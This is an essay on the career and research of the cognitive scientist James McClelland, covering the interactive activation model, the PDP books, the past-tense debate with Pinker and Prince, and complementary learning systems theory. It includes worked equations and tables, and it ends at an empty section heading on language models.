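# James L. McClelland: career and work, from Columbia and Penn to Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and DeepMind

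## Education, the San Diego years and the PDP books, 1970–1986

James L. (Jay) McClelland, born in 1948, is an American cognitive scientist who holds the Lucie Stern chair in the social sciences at Stanford University. In the 1980s he and the psychologist David Rumelhart led the group that revived neural networks as models of the mind. A neural network is a model made of many simple units. Each unit has a changing level of activation and excites or inhibits other units through connections of different strengths.

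McClelland earned a BA in psychology from Columbia in 1970 and a doctorate in cognitive psychology from the University of Pennsylvania in June 1975. By then he was already an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), where he had started in 1974. McClelland (2016), in *Vita*, gives his thesis title as *Preliminary letter identification in the perception of words and nonwords* but doesn't name a supervisor. The entry *James L. McClelland* in Neurotree, a user-edited academic family tree, lists the psychologist Paul Rozin as his mentor at Penn. This is weak evidence, so Rozin's role is probable at best.

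### The computer as a model of the mind

The psychology McClelland met as a graduate student modeled the mind on the digital computer. According to the symbolic theory, thinking is the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, as in a conventional program. A history of McClelland's group from the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for federally funded research, illustrates the theory with the past tense. The program takes a present-tense verb and adds *d* if the verb ends in *e* and *ed* otherwise. Such a rule works even for a verb the speaker has never heard, which is a large part of the theory's appeal. Researchers agreed that the brain ran the program, but most thought the brain's wiring was irrelevant to what the program did.

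In the laboratory this outlook took the form of discrete stage theory, which McClelland describes in *The Emergent Mind*, a podcast interview from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute. If a person takes 750 milliseconds to press a button to indicate "yes, I recognize this," the theorist divides that time among encoding the stimulus, comparing it with memory, deciding, and responding. Each stage finishes before the next begins. The experimenter then looks for factors that lengthen only one stage.

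Psychologists had good reasons to adopt this approach. The behaviorists, who had dominated American psychology, held that scientists should not speculate about what goes on inside the head. The computer showed that a physical thing could pass through a series of internal steps between input and output, and that one could write those steps down exactly. Stage theory also made testable predictions about reaction times. McClelland grants most of this, but he objects that psychologists turned a useful way out of behaviorism into a commitment to step-by-step logic.

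His doubts came from biology. He had studied sensory physiology and animal learning, and in *From Brain to Machine* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, he points to recordings from single neurons in a cat's cortex as the animal looked at line segments. The responses were continuous and depended on context, and he couldn't reconcile them with the abstractions of the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who treated language as rule-governed symbol processing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jay McClelland*, he recalls that a leading 1967 textbook dismissed the nervous system as a side issue for the study of mind.

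But physiology alone could not settle whether the mind works by manipulating symbols. Someone who believes it does can accept that neurons' responses are graded and noisy and still hold that neurons implement a rule-following program, much as transistors with continuous voltages implement a digital one. To challenge that theory, McClelland needed evidence from behavior, which he found in how people read.

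### Letters in words

Psychologists had known since the 1880s that people report letters more accurately from a briefly flashed word than from a random string, but a reader who sees only part of a word can guess the rest. *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) describes a 1969 experiment by Gerald Reicher that controlled for such guessing. Reicher flashed a display, covered it with a patterned mask, and then asked which of two letters had appeared in one position. If the word was PEEL, the choices for the last position might be L and P. Both make a word (PEEL, PEEP), so knowing how to spell doesn't favor either. People still identified letters more accurately in words than in nonwords. They were even more accurate with letters in words than with a single letter shown alone, which is hard to explain by forgetting, since one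 letter should be no easier to forget than four.

At Penn, McClelland worked on this effect with James Johnston, who wrote his own dissertation on letters in words there in 1974. Their first joint experiment, published in 1973, compared a letter inside a word, such as the E in READ, with the same letter in a row of number signs (#E##). With a bright display followed by a patterned mask, people chose correctly 80% of the time for words and 65% for the isolated letter. With a dim display followed by a blank field, the figures were 78% and 73%. Johnston and McClelland set the exposure times separately for the two viewing conditions, so only the gaps within each condition are meaningful. The gap was 15 points with the bright display and 5 with the dim one.

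Their 1974 *Science* paper, "Perception of letters in words: Seek not and ye shall find," examined attention. People perceived a letter in a word less well when they focused on a single letter position. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that people identify letters first and then recognize the word, because focusing on a letter should then help them identify it, or at worst make no difference.

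In a further experiment, published in 1977, the two men added pseudowords, which are pronounceable strings like TEEL that aren't words. Accuracy was 80% for letters in words, 78% for letters in pseudowords and 66% for single letters, and the difference between words and pseudowords was not statistically reliable. So the advantage over single letters can't come simply from a stored copy of the word shown. A symbolic theorist can readily explain this by saying that readers apply rules about which letter sequences English allows.

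The experiments made it look implausible that readers identify each letter before consulting any knowledge of words, but displacing that theory would take a worked-out alternative. Johnston and McClelland themselves suggested in 1973 that letters in words might pass more quickly into some form that a mask can't erase, which a stage theorist could accept. The Golden Goose Award's history therefore overstates the case when it says that symbolic models could not explain context effects at all because they had to identify each letter first.

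### The interactive activation model

Rumelhart was moving toward one from another direction. He was a mathematical psychologist who had joined UCSD in 1967 and spent several years trying to build symbolic programs that understood stories. In one of his favorites, a girl named Margie hears the ice cream truck, remembers her birthday money and runs into the house. Any reader knows why she runs inside, but getting a program to infer it was very hard because each part of the interpretation depends on the others. In a 1977 paper on reading, he argued that the same is true at every level, with strokes, letters, words and meanings all constraining one another at the same time. The mechanism he proposed then was a set of "experts," one for each level, that exchanged hypotheses.

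McClelland says the paper did not seem important to him at first but came to preoccupy him. In the same period he heard a talk by James Anderson, who used linear algebra to simulate memory and categorization in networks of model neurons, and in 1977, while walking across campus, he decided that neural networks would answer his questions about the mind. His cascade model, published in 1979, replaced discrete stages with levels of processing that all work at once, each continuously passing partial results to the next. When he and Rumelhart found over coffee that they were building models of closely related findings, they began working together. The resulting model used neuron-like units in place of the experts, and Rumelhart and McClelland describe it in the second part of their paper (1982) as a combination of the 1977 reading model and the cascade model.

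The interactive activation model has units at three levels. Feature units detect the presence or absence of each of 14 line segments in each letter position. Each letter unit stands for one letter in one position, so an initial T and a final T have separate units. Each word unit stands for one of 1,179 common four-letter words.

Detected features excite the letters that contain them and inhibit the letters that don't. Letters excite the words they fit and inhibit the others. Active words inhibit one another, since a string can be only one word, and send excitation back to their own letters. This feedback makes the model interactive, because it lets knowledge of words change the activation of letters while the reader is still identifying them.

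Time advances in small cycles. On each one, every unit adds up its input from the active units connected to it:

$$n_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} e_j - \sum_k \gamma_{ik} i_k$$

Here $e_j$ is the activation of a unit that excites unit $i$, $i_k$ that of a unit that inhibits it, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are the connection weights, meaning the strength with which one unit affects another. Units at or below zero send nothing. The new activation is the old one, minus some decay toward the unit's resting level $r_i$, plus the effect of the input:

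$$a_i(t+1) = a_i(t) - 0.07\,[a_i(t) - r_i] + \begin{cases} n_i\,[1 - a_i(t)] & \text{if } n_i > 0 \\ n_i\,[a_i(t) + 0.2] & \text{if } n_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

The terms in the last brackets keep activation between −0.2 and 1. As a unit's activation approaches 1, further excitation raises it less and less.

Suppose someone sees WORK and the four letter units are held at an activation of 0.4. This value is for illustration, but the weights below are the published ones. Suppose also that there are only two word units, *work* and *word*, both starting at a resting level of zero. Each matching letter adds 0.07 times its activation to a word unit's input, and each mismatching letter subtracts 0.04 times its activation. *Work* matches all four letters, so its input is 4 × 0.07 × 0.4 = 0.112. *Word* matches three letters but not the K, so its input is 0.084 − 0.016 = 0.068. From the second cycle on,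 each word unit also subtracts 0.21 times its activation from the other's input.

| Cycle | *work* | *word* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.337 | 0.123 |

The two words start with fairly similar activations. By the fifth cycle, *work* is nearly three times as active as *word*, which has begun to fall, even though the system has no rule for picking the best match.

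Each word unit then feeds back 0.30 times its activation to each of its letters, so *work* adds about 0.10 to the input of the K. *Word* adds 0.04 to the input of a final D, but the D stays off because a single visible stroke that doesn't belong in a D subtracts 0.15, and the features that do belong add only 0.005 each. Context strengthens letters that fit the visual evidence but rarely activates one that doesn't.

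McClelland and Rumelhart's own run used a harder case, in which the visible strokes of the last letter fit both K and R. The activations of the two letter units rose together for a few cycles. Then feedback from the word unit for *work* raised K's activation above R's, since WORR is not a word, and K reached about 0.8.

To compare the model with people they needed a rule for responses. They assumed that a person reads out letters from a slow running average of activation, which means a letter that is active only briefly may never get reported. A mask wipes out the features and drives the letter units down. A letter in a word has climbed higher by then, thanks to feedback, and so has a better chance of surviving. The proportions of correct choices came out like this:

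| Experiment | Condition | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973, bright display, patterned mask | Letter in word | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| | Letter among number signs | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 1973, dim display, blank field | Letter in word | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| | Letter among number signs | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 1977 | Word | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| | Pseudoword | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| | Single letter | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Johnston, 1978 | Context allowing few letters | 0.77 | 0.77 |
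| | Context allowing many letters | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The pseudoword row matters most for the argument with symbolic theory. MAVE has no word unit, but it partly activates 16 word units, including *have*, *gave* and *save*, and their combined feedback supports the letters on display. So the model behaves as though it followed the rules of English spelling, although it contains only words and connections. Johnston's 1978 experiment is evidence against another rival explanation, that a word helps by narrowing down the possible letters. Three letters complete _HIP and nine complete _INK, yet people did about equally well with both.

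Only two of the model's settings, the chance of detecting each feature and the timing of the mask, changed from one experiment to another. But McClelland and Rumelhart found the remaining values through a long search for numbers that would reproduce these same experiments, so the close agreement in the table is weaker evidence than a set of predictions would be. The model also gives twice the observed word advantage with dim displays. Better evidence came in the second part of the paper, where certain unpronounceable consonant strings also produced a large benefit. The model predicted this result, which a theory based on pronounceability would not.

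The 1981 model also did not account for people reporting the right letter in the wrong place, or for the attention effect from the *Science* paper. McClelland and Rumelhart took up both in the second part. The model needed strong inhibition from features to letters and weak inhibition from letters to words, a difference they called puzzling. The psychologist Dominic Massaro later raised a more serious problem, and McClelland conceded in a 2013 retrospective that the model had missed aspects of the data that simpler probabilistic models captured easily. It still became a standard part of reading research. *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*, a 2024 review, treats it as the model that most shaped its author's work on letter and word recognition.

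For McClelland and Rumelhart themselves the main thing missing was learning. They had set every connection by hand.

### The PDP group and its books

By then Donald Norman, the senior scientist in Rumelhart's laboratory at San Diego, had obtained money from the Sloan Foundation for postdoctoral researchers from several fields. One applicant was Geoffrey Hinton, whose artificial intelligence dissertation at Edinburgh was on how a network of interacting constraints might interpret a visual scene. UCSD first turned him down, then called with an offer two hours after he had accepted a job elsewhere.

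Sources differ on when McClelland arrived in San Diego. According to the Golden Goose Award's history, he came in 1978, held his position until 1980 and returned for six months in 1982. Stanford HAI says he joined the team in the early 1980s. The earlier date is more likely right, since McClelland remembers meeting Hinton in the late 1970s, and Hinton and Anderson organized a conference on network models of memory at UCSD in 1979 or 1980. The later date fits his return visit, when the three men began working as a formal group.

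Hinton changed the project in two ways. The 1981 model used one unit for each word, but Hinton argued for distributed representation, in which an item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. He also suggested a different approach to learning. McClelland and Rumelhart had been looking to biology for the rules by which connections change, and Hinton told them to start with the problem they wanted the network to solve, define a measure of its error, and work out which weight changes would reduce it.

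This addressed an old problem. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt had built the Perceptron, a machine that learned in 50 trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. It had only one layer of adjustable connections, and in a 1969 book Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert argued that such a machine has basic limits on what it can learn. The book helped turn the field toward symbolic methods. Rumelhart followed Hinton's advice and developed backpropagation, which trains a network with several layers by passing the output error backward to adjust the earlier weights. Other researchers had developed related methods.

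When Hinton came back in 1982, he, Rumelhart and McClelland founded the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) Research Group and planned a book. PDP was their name for a form of connectionism, the view that knowledge lies in connection weights and that thought arises from the interaction of units. Physicists, neurobiologists and mathematicians joined them. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, came to the meetings because he had become interested in how the brain supports vision.

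McClelland spent 1982 to 1984 away from San Diego, as a visiting scientist at MIT, where Chomsky and Fodor had argued for symbolic theories of the mind, and a visiting scholar in Harvard's psychology department. He left UCSD for Carnegie Mellon in 1984, two years before the PDP books came out.

MIT Press published *Parallel Distributed Processing* in two volumes in 1986. The Golden Goose Award's history reduces the framework to three principles:

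- Processing is spread across the units of the network, with no central processor in charge.
- Learning consists of changes in the strengths of connections, and these changes depend on the signals passing between units.
- The network doesn't store memories like files in a computer. It reconstructs past experience from the connection strengths it has learned.

The 1981 model meets only the first of these, since it did not learn and used a separate unit for each word. The third is probably the furthest from the symbolic theory. A PDP network stores many memories in the same weights, so one cannot look up a single memory the way one can open a conventional program's file and read a rule or fact.

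Rumelhart was first author of the work as a whole, which McClelland considered fully justified by the depth of Rumelhart's ideas, but McClelland's name comes first on the second volume. The three founders divided the three opening chapters among themselves. Judging by the order of names, McClelland presumably drafted the general case for the approach, Rumelhart the formal framework, and Hinton the chapter on distributed representations. McClelland contributed to twelve chapters and wrote two of them alone. In another, he and the UCSD linguist Jeffrey Elman described TRACE, which applies interactive activation to speech perception. Others dealt with memory, amnesia and sentence comprehension.

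Hinton was going to be the third editor of the PDP books. He pulled out in 1985, convinced that the future lay with Boltzmann machines, networks of units that switch on and off at random with probabilities set by their inputs. He has since called this a big mistake, because backpropagation turned out to work better. He still contributed chapters, including four with McClelland. Rumelhart and McClelland wrote the chapter that drew the most criticism without him. It described a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs with no rule for adding *ed*.

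## Carnegie Mellon, 1984–2006: the dispute over rules, a theory of memory and a new brain research center

McClelland joined Carnegie Mellon as an associate professor in 1984 and became a full professor the next year. In his vita he also lists a joint appointment in computer science from 1987, the title of University Professor from 2001 and the Walter Van Dyke Bingham chair from 2002. Carnegie Mellon was an unlikely place for a connectionist to work because Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were on the faculty. The Carnegie Mellon Neuroscience Institute begins its timeline of the university's work with their Logic Theorist of 1956, the first artificial intelligence program, which worked by manipulating symbols.

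### A network that learned the past tense

During his Pittsburgh years, McClelland was in a long dispute over *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter he wrote with Rumelhart for the PDP books. Young children often say *came* and *went* correctly at first, then start to say *comed* and *goed*, and only later return to the right forms. They also tend to say *ricked* as the past tense of an invented verb such as *rick*. They can't have copied these forms from adults, so many linguists concluded that children work out a rule.

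The network that Rumelhart and McClelland offered instead has 460 input units for the sounds of the verb's stem and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, with a connection from every input unit to every output unit. Each unit stands for a combination of features in three neighboring sounds. One of the units that *came* turns on, for example, stands for a vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air. A word is the set of units it turns on. Each output unit $i$ adds up the weights from the active input units to get a total, $net_i$, and turns on with probability

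$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(net_i - \theta_i)/T}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the unit's threshold and $T$ sets how random the response is. All weights start at zero. After each verb, the program compares the output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, the program raises the weights from the active inputs by 1 and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit came on wrongly, it does the reverse. This is Rosenblatt's old perceptron procedure, not backpropagation, and the network has only one layer of adjustable connections.

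Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy network of eight inputs and eight outputs to explain why this should reproduce the children's sequence. Every input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule keeps the first two and switches 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. They first trained the network on these two patterns, 20 times each, and it got each output unit right about 90% of the time. Training on only two patterns gives no basis for treating one as the rule and the other as the exception.

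Then they trained it on all 18 possible patterns, 17 of them regular. After ten rounds the network was swapping the last unit of 1-4-7 as well, because nearly every trial had pushed the weights toward swapping. Once it had almost stopped making mistakes on the regular patterns, most of the remaining corrections came from 1-4-7, the exception. The weights from units 1 and 4 slowly grew strong enough to prevent the swap, and by 500 rounds the network got every pattern right nearly all the time.

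The full simulation followed the same plan. The network was trained for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then for another 190 rounds on those ten and 410 less common verbs, 334 of which were regular. From about round 11 to round 30 it favored forms like *comed* for the common irregular verbs, and then the correct forms gradually recovered. Like children, it did better on verbs like *hit*, which don't change, than on other irregular verbs, and it most often treated verbs like *blow* as regular.

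The harder test used 86 verbs that were not in the network's training data. The network got over 90% of the sound features right. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was among its strong candidates, and it also produced *wept* from *weep* and *clung* from *cling*. But it had no strong candidate for *jump* or *pump*, and it produced *membled* instead of *mailed* and *toureder* instead of *toured*.

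Rumelhart and McClelland thought rules could still be useful as descriptions. They compared them to a description of a honeycomb, an example they owed to the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, and the wax contains no statement of the rule.

### The objections of 1988

The most detailed reply came from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), they call the model a tour de force and praise it for making exact predictions, which theories of child language rarely made, but then criticize it in detail.

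Pinker and Prince first examine the network's performance. They count 24 failures on the 72 new regular verbs; from Rumelhart and McClelland's figures, the number would be 12. Both counts are correct. Rumelhart and McClelland counted a success whenever the right form was a strong candidate, even if a wrong one was too, while Pinker and Prince required the right form to be the only strong candidate. Pinker and Prince's standard is the fairer test of whether the network knows English as an adult does, since adults don't waver between *kid* and *kidded* as the past tense of *kid*.

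Pinker and Prince attribute these failures to the network's lack of a variable that can stand for any verb stem. A rule that adds *-ed* to a stem works on *jump* however few similar verbs the speaker has met. The network only links particular sounds to particular sounds, so it can fail to produce a clear answer for an unfamiliar combination. Because it works only from sounds, it also can't give *ring* and *wring* different past tenses. Its code for sounds is flawed too. With this code, the network can't distinguish *albal* from *albalbal*, different words in the Australian language Oykangand, and it could learn to reverse every word as easily as to copy it, although no human language forms words by reversal.

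Pinker and Prince's objection about children is probably the most damaging. The network began making errors like *comed* just when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to 80%. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended this jump by arguing that children learn past tenses only for verbs they already know well, and that a child's vocabulary suddenly expands at some point. Pinker and Prince checked the vocabularies of three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, in existing records. About half of the verbs the children used were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors began.

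They also sketched a simple program that learns rules. Each rule gains strength with every verb that fits it, and the rules compete to produce the past tense. Like the network, the program can get an irregular verb right and later get it wrong. This makes the original demonstration much weaker, because the sequence of errors doesn't favor either networks or rules.

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whom McClelland later named as champions of the symbolic view, made a more general argument in the same year. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John," a property they called systematicity. A symbolic theory needs no special explanation for it, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. But one could build a network that represents one of these thoughts and not the other, so connectionism by itself doesn't explain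 why human minds are never like that. If a connectionist added structured symbols to the network, Fodor and Pylyshyn said, the network would just be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

Pinker and Prince call this last possibility "implementational connectionism." They contrast it with "eliminative" connectionism, in which networks replace rules as the explanation of thought, and they take Rumelhart and McClelland to be arguing for the latter. The past-tense model can't settle the question of systematicity, because it handles one word at a time and has no sentences to rearrange.

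### The exchange of 2002

In 2002 the two sides argued the case again in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Pinker with the neuroscientist Michael Ullman and McClelland with Karalyn Patterson, a neuropsychologist in Cambridge, England. By then Pinker's theory included part of the opposing one. It held that people store irregular forms in a memory that works rather like a network, which is why they sometimes offer *splung* as the past tense of the invented verb *spling*. In this theory, a rule adds *-ed* if memory supplies no form.

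In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson draw three predictions from this theory and argue that all of them fail. The first is that children should acquire the rule suddenly. Pinker's group had reported that Adam went from never marking regular past tenses to marking 100% of them within three months. McClelland and Patterson reply that the 100% figure rests on eight observations, and that the full records show a gradual rise over about a year. This is a good reply to Pinker, who had written of a "Eureka" moment, but it doesn't count against rules in general, because rules gained strength gradually in the program that he and Prince had sketched in 1988.

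They also argue that a true rule should apply equally to every verb, whatever it sounds like or means. In one experiment they cite, people rated regular past tenses of invented verbs more highly when the verb resembled a group of real verbs that are all regular, such as those ending like *rush* and *laugh*. In another, people leaned toward *frank* as the past tense of *frink* when the context suggested drinking, and more often chose *frinked* when it suggested something like blinking. These results are harder for Pinker to explain because his rule is supposed to apply regardless of sound or meaning.

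The third prediction is that brain damage could impair the rule and spare memory. Ullman had described a patient who produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20% of regular ones. McClelland and Patterson point out that the regular forms in his test ended in more consonants than the irregular ones, 2.0 on average against 1.2, and so were harder to say. This weakens the evidence for two mechanisms but doesn't show that there is only one.

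Pinker and Ullman also had strong evidence from verbs that come from nouns. People say that soldiers *ringed* the city, not *rang* it, and that a politician *grandstanded*, not *grandstood*. In their view, the noun origin cuts these verbs off from the stored forms *rang* and *stood*, so people apply the regular rule. They argued that a change of meaning alone doesn't have this effect, since *understood* and *took off* keep their irregular forms despite having little to do with standing or taking. McClelland and Patterson cited experiments in which a verb's meaning affected which past tense people chose, but its origin in a noun did not.

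The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Both accepted that memory for irregular verbs works by similarity, and Pinker and Ullman allowed that people may store many regular forms as well. The two sides still disagreed about whether any process in the mind treats a word as a verb regardless of its sound and meaning, and about whether regular and irregular forms need separate mechanisms.

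Later networks fixed many of the original's technical faults with intermediate layers and better codes for sound. Some had extra units to protect the *-ed* ending, while others had one output unit for each kind of past-tense change and left another process to produce the word. Pinker and Ullman objected that such designs assume a rule. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a network of the kind then used for machine translation and found that it avoided most of the failures Pinker and Prince had listed. The following year Maria Corkery and colleagues reported that the network's choices for invented verbs matched people's less closely than those of an older rule-based model. So networks can learn the English past tense well, which was in doubt in 1988, but this doesn't establish that people learn it in the same way.

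Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) say it isn't clear who won the debate, but they think the model helped shift the study of language toward the statistics of what learners hear. Both had worked with McClelland, so they were not neutral judges, though their verdict on who won is modest.

### Why the brain might need two ways to learn

The verb network generalizes because every verb shares the same weights, but this sharing also means that new learning can disrupt what the network has already learned. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the first. People don't forget like this, so the result looked like serious evidence against networks as models of memory.

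For example, suppose an output unit for "can fly" gets input from a unit for *bird* and from a separate unit for each species. Its activation is the sum of the weights from the units that are on, and learning changes those weights by equal amounts until the activation matches the target. The network first learns that robins fly (a target of 1) and then that penguins don't (a target of 0).

| Training | *bird* weight | *robin* weight | *penguin* weight | Robin flies | Penguin flies |
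|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Then penguin only | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Then penguin and robin in turn | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last two rows both start from the first. Training on penguins alone corrects the network's output for the penguin partly by lowering the weight from *bird*, which the robin also depends on. With no robins in the training, there are no robin errors to raise the weight again. If the two birds alternate, training corrects each mistake about the robin as it appears, and the network settles on weights that are right for both.

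In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly ran a larger simulation of the same kind. Their network had learned facts about eight plants and animals, including the robin, the canary and the salmon. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When they presented the penguin alone, the network learned about it quickly, but its knowledge of the other plants and animals was badly damaged. When they mixed the penguin in with the old items, a method they called interleaving, learning took longer but did little harm to the network's existing knowledge.

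An animal can't always learn this slowly, since it may need to remember something that happened only once. The paper therefore proposes that the brain has two systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores a new experience at once, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other experiences. Later it reinstates the experience in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, many times, in between other experiences. Each time, the connections in the neocortex change a little, so that over a long period it absorbs the new information and keeps the structure it has built up from everything else. McClelland and his coauthors thus used an objection to neural networks to explain why the brain is organized this way.

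The main evidence comes from amnesia. McClelland and colleagues note that damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but leaves remote ones intact. The best-known case is Henry Molaison, who lost much of his hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953. Afterward he could form hardly any new lasting memories of events, though he still remembered much from his early life. Animal experiments allow more exact timing. In 1992 Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow gave rats shocks in a particular chamber and later damaged the hippocampus. Rats that had the operation a day after the shocks no longer showed fear of the chamber, but those that had it four weeks later still did, as one would expect if the neocortex gradually takes over a memory.

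Some evidence conflicts with the theory. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch argued in 1997 that extensive hippocampal damage can also impair vivid memories of events from decades earlier, which suggests that the neocortex never takes over such memories completely. There is a stronger case for two systems that learn at different speeds than for a full transfer of memories from one to the other. The theory's basic idea drew on earlier work by the neuroscientist David Marr, as McClelland acknowledged in a 2016 update written with Kumaran and Hassabis of DeepMind.

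### The Center for the Neural Basis of Cognition

This kind of work needed people who understood both networks and brains, but few graduate programs trained them. In 1989 McClelland and Walt Schneider, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, started a small joint program for students from psychology, neuroscience and computer science. Heuring writes in *30 Years of Cognitive Shifts* that students and faculty presented their research to one another at weekly pizza nights. Schneider recalls that at first he could tell each student's field from the talk, because the student got that field right and made mistakes about the others, but that he could no longer do so once the students had spent some time in the program.

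The two universities built on this in 1994 by founding the Center for the Neural Basis of Cognition with a gift from the Richard King Mellon Foundation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon, University of Pittsburgh Celebrate 20 Years of Advancing Brain Research* (2014) and the Neuroscience Institute's timeline both put the gift at $12 million. Heuring gives $16 million, which is probably a mistake or includes later money.

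McClelland was Carnegie Mellon's co-director from the start. Pittsburgh's first co-director is less certain. It was probably not the neurobiologist Peter Strick, who was still publishing from Syracuse, New York, in the mid-1990s, though the Carnegie Mellon Neuroscience Institute calls him and McClelland the center's founders in a photo caption. Strick was Pittsburgh's co-director by 2014.

The center trained doctoral students to study the same question with behavioral experiments, brain recordings and computer models. According to a grant summary from around 2000 in the database Grantome, students came from seven departments and took four core courses, in basic, systems, cognitive and computational neuroscience. These courses often overlapped little with their home departments' requirements. The program then had 51 participants, and all 17 of its graduates had gone on to research careers.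 According to Carnegie Mellon, enrollment grew from 11 graduate students in 1994 to 139 in 2014, eight years after McClelland left.

Raising money seems to have been a large part of McClelland's job. He lists grants for the doctoral program and for shared computers. The largest grant he lists, $9.7 million from the National Institute of Mental Health for 2002 to 2007, funded models of cognition constrained by what is known about the brain.

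McClelland did much of his research in these years with collaborators. He and Elman, who had stayed in San Diego, tested whether knowing a word changes how people hear the sounds next to it. In 1989 he and Mark Seidenberg built a network that learned to read words aloud, and they worked with Patterson to use it to study dyslexia caused by brain damage. Neurotree lists Randall O'Reilly, Yuko Munakata and Timothy Rogers among his graduate students. O'Reilly worked on the memory theory. Munakata and McClelland studied why babies seem to know that a hidden object still exists months before they will reach for it. Rogers and McClelland wrote *Semantic Cognition* (2004), a book about how the slow system in the neocortex acquires general knowledge. McClelland left Carnegie Mellon and the center for Stanford in 2006.

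## Stanford and DeepMind since 2006

At Stanford, McClelland started a second interdisciplinary center, originally called the Center for Mind, Brain and Computation. It had added "Technology" to its name by March 2019. Stanford dates both his professorship and his directorship of the center from 2006, but McClelland dates its founding to 2007 on his home page. 2006 may just be the year he arrived.

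The Stanford center had much the same purpose as the one in Pittsburgh. A federal training grant, IGERT's *Emergent Functions of Neural Systems*, supported a new graduate program at Stanford on how abilities such as perception and decision making arise in the brain. The center also has a membership program for students who have already begun a Stanford PhD, which the university presents as a way to learn approaches from outside their own department or lab.

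McClelland chaired the psychology department from fall 2009 to summer 2012. Besides the Lucie Stern chair, he has courtesy appointments in linguistics and computer science. In April 2026, the podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?* still listed him as holding the chair and directing the center, so he probably holds both posts in late 2026.

He has also been a consulting research scientist at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. His public profiles give no start date, but he was writing with DeepMind researchers by 2016, and his home page listed the post by March 2019. The announcement of an October 2025 talk, *Are People Still Smarter than Machines?*, also listed it. There is no clear record of whether it continued through 2026. The known results of his work with DeepMind are all research papers.

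### Revising the theory of memory

The first of these papers updated the theory that the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues had reported results that conflicted with the theory. After rats had spent several weeks learning where in an arena to find each of six flavors of food, they learned two new pairs of flavor and place in a single trial each. Damage to the hippocampus two days later did not erase the new memories, although under the original theory the neocortex should have needed much longer to take them over.

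McClelland replied in 2013 that the neocortex has to learn slowly only when new information conflicts with existing knowledge. He went back to the kind of network he had used in 1995, whose knowledge of other animals had degraded when it learned about the penguin. The network could quickly learn new items that fitted its existing categories without this damage. Kumaran and colleagues included this result in the 2016 update.

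In 2020 McClelland, McNaughton and Andrew Lampinen used simplified networks to explain why. Suppose a signal passes through two connections in a row. The first, with weight $w_1$, belongs to the new item alone, and the second, with weight $w_2$, is shared with similar items. If the target output is $t$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, backpropagation changes the first weight by

$$\Delta w_1 = \eta\, w_2\,(t - w_2 w_1)$$

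In an illustrative case, the target is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and $w_1$ starts at 0.01. The first step adds 0.099 to $w_1$ if the network already uses the shared connection, so that $w_2$ is 1, but only about 0.001 if the connection is new and $w_2$ is also 0.01. So at first the network learns the ways a penguin is a typical bird about a hundred times faster than the ways it is unlike anything the network has learned before. Only the unfamiliar part needs interleaving, and the network can often interleave it with just related items instead of everything it has learned.

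This saves the theory but makes it harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any case of fast learning to consistency with prior knowledge unless someone has measured that consistency beforehand. The 2020 paper reduces this problem by defining consistency mathematically, at least for simple networks.

The 2016 update also added the proposals that the hippocampus can replay some experiences more often than others, depending on the animal's goals, and that it contributes to generalization. For example, someone who sees a woman walking a dog, and later a man walking the same dog, may infer that the man and woman know each other, because recalling one event brings back the other.

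Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland also drew a connection with AI. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing network stored its past experiences and trained on random samples of them, which prevents recent experience from dominating training, much as interleaving does. But Long-Ji Lin had used this technique in 1992, before McClelland and his colleagues published their theory, so the theory was not its source.

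### Language and language models

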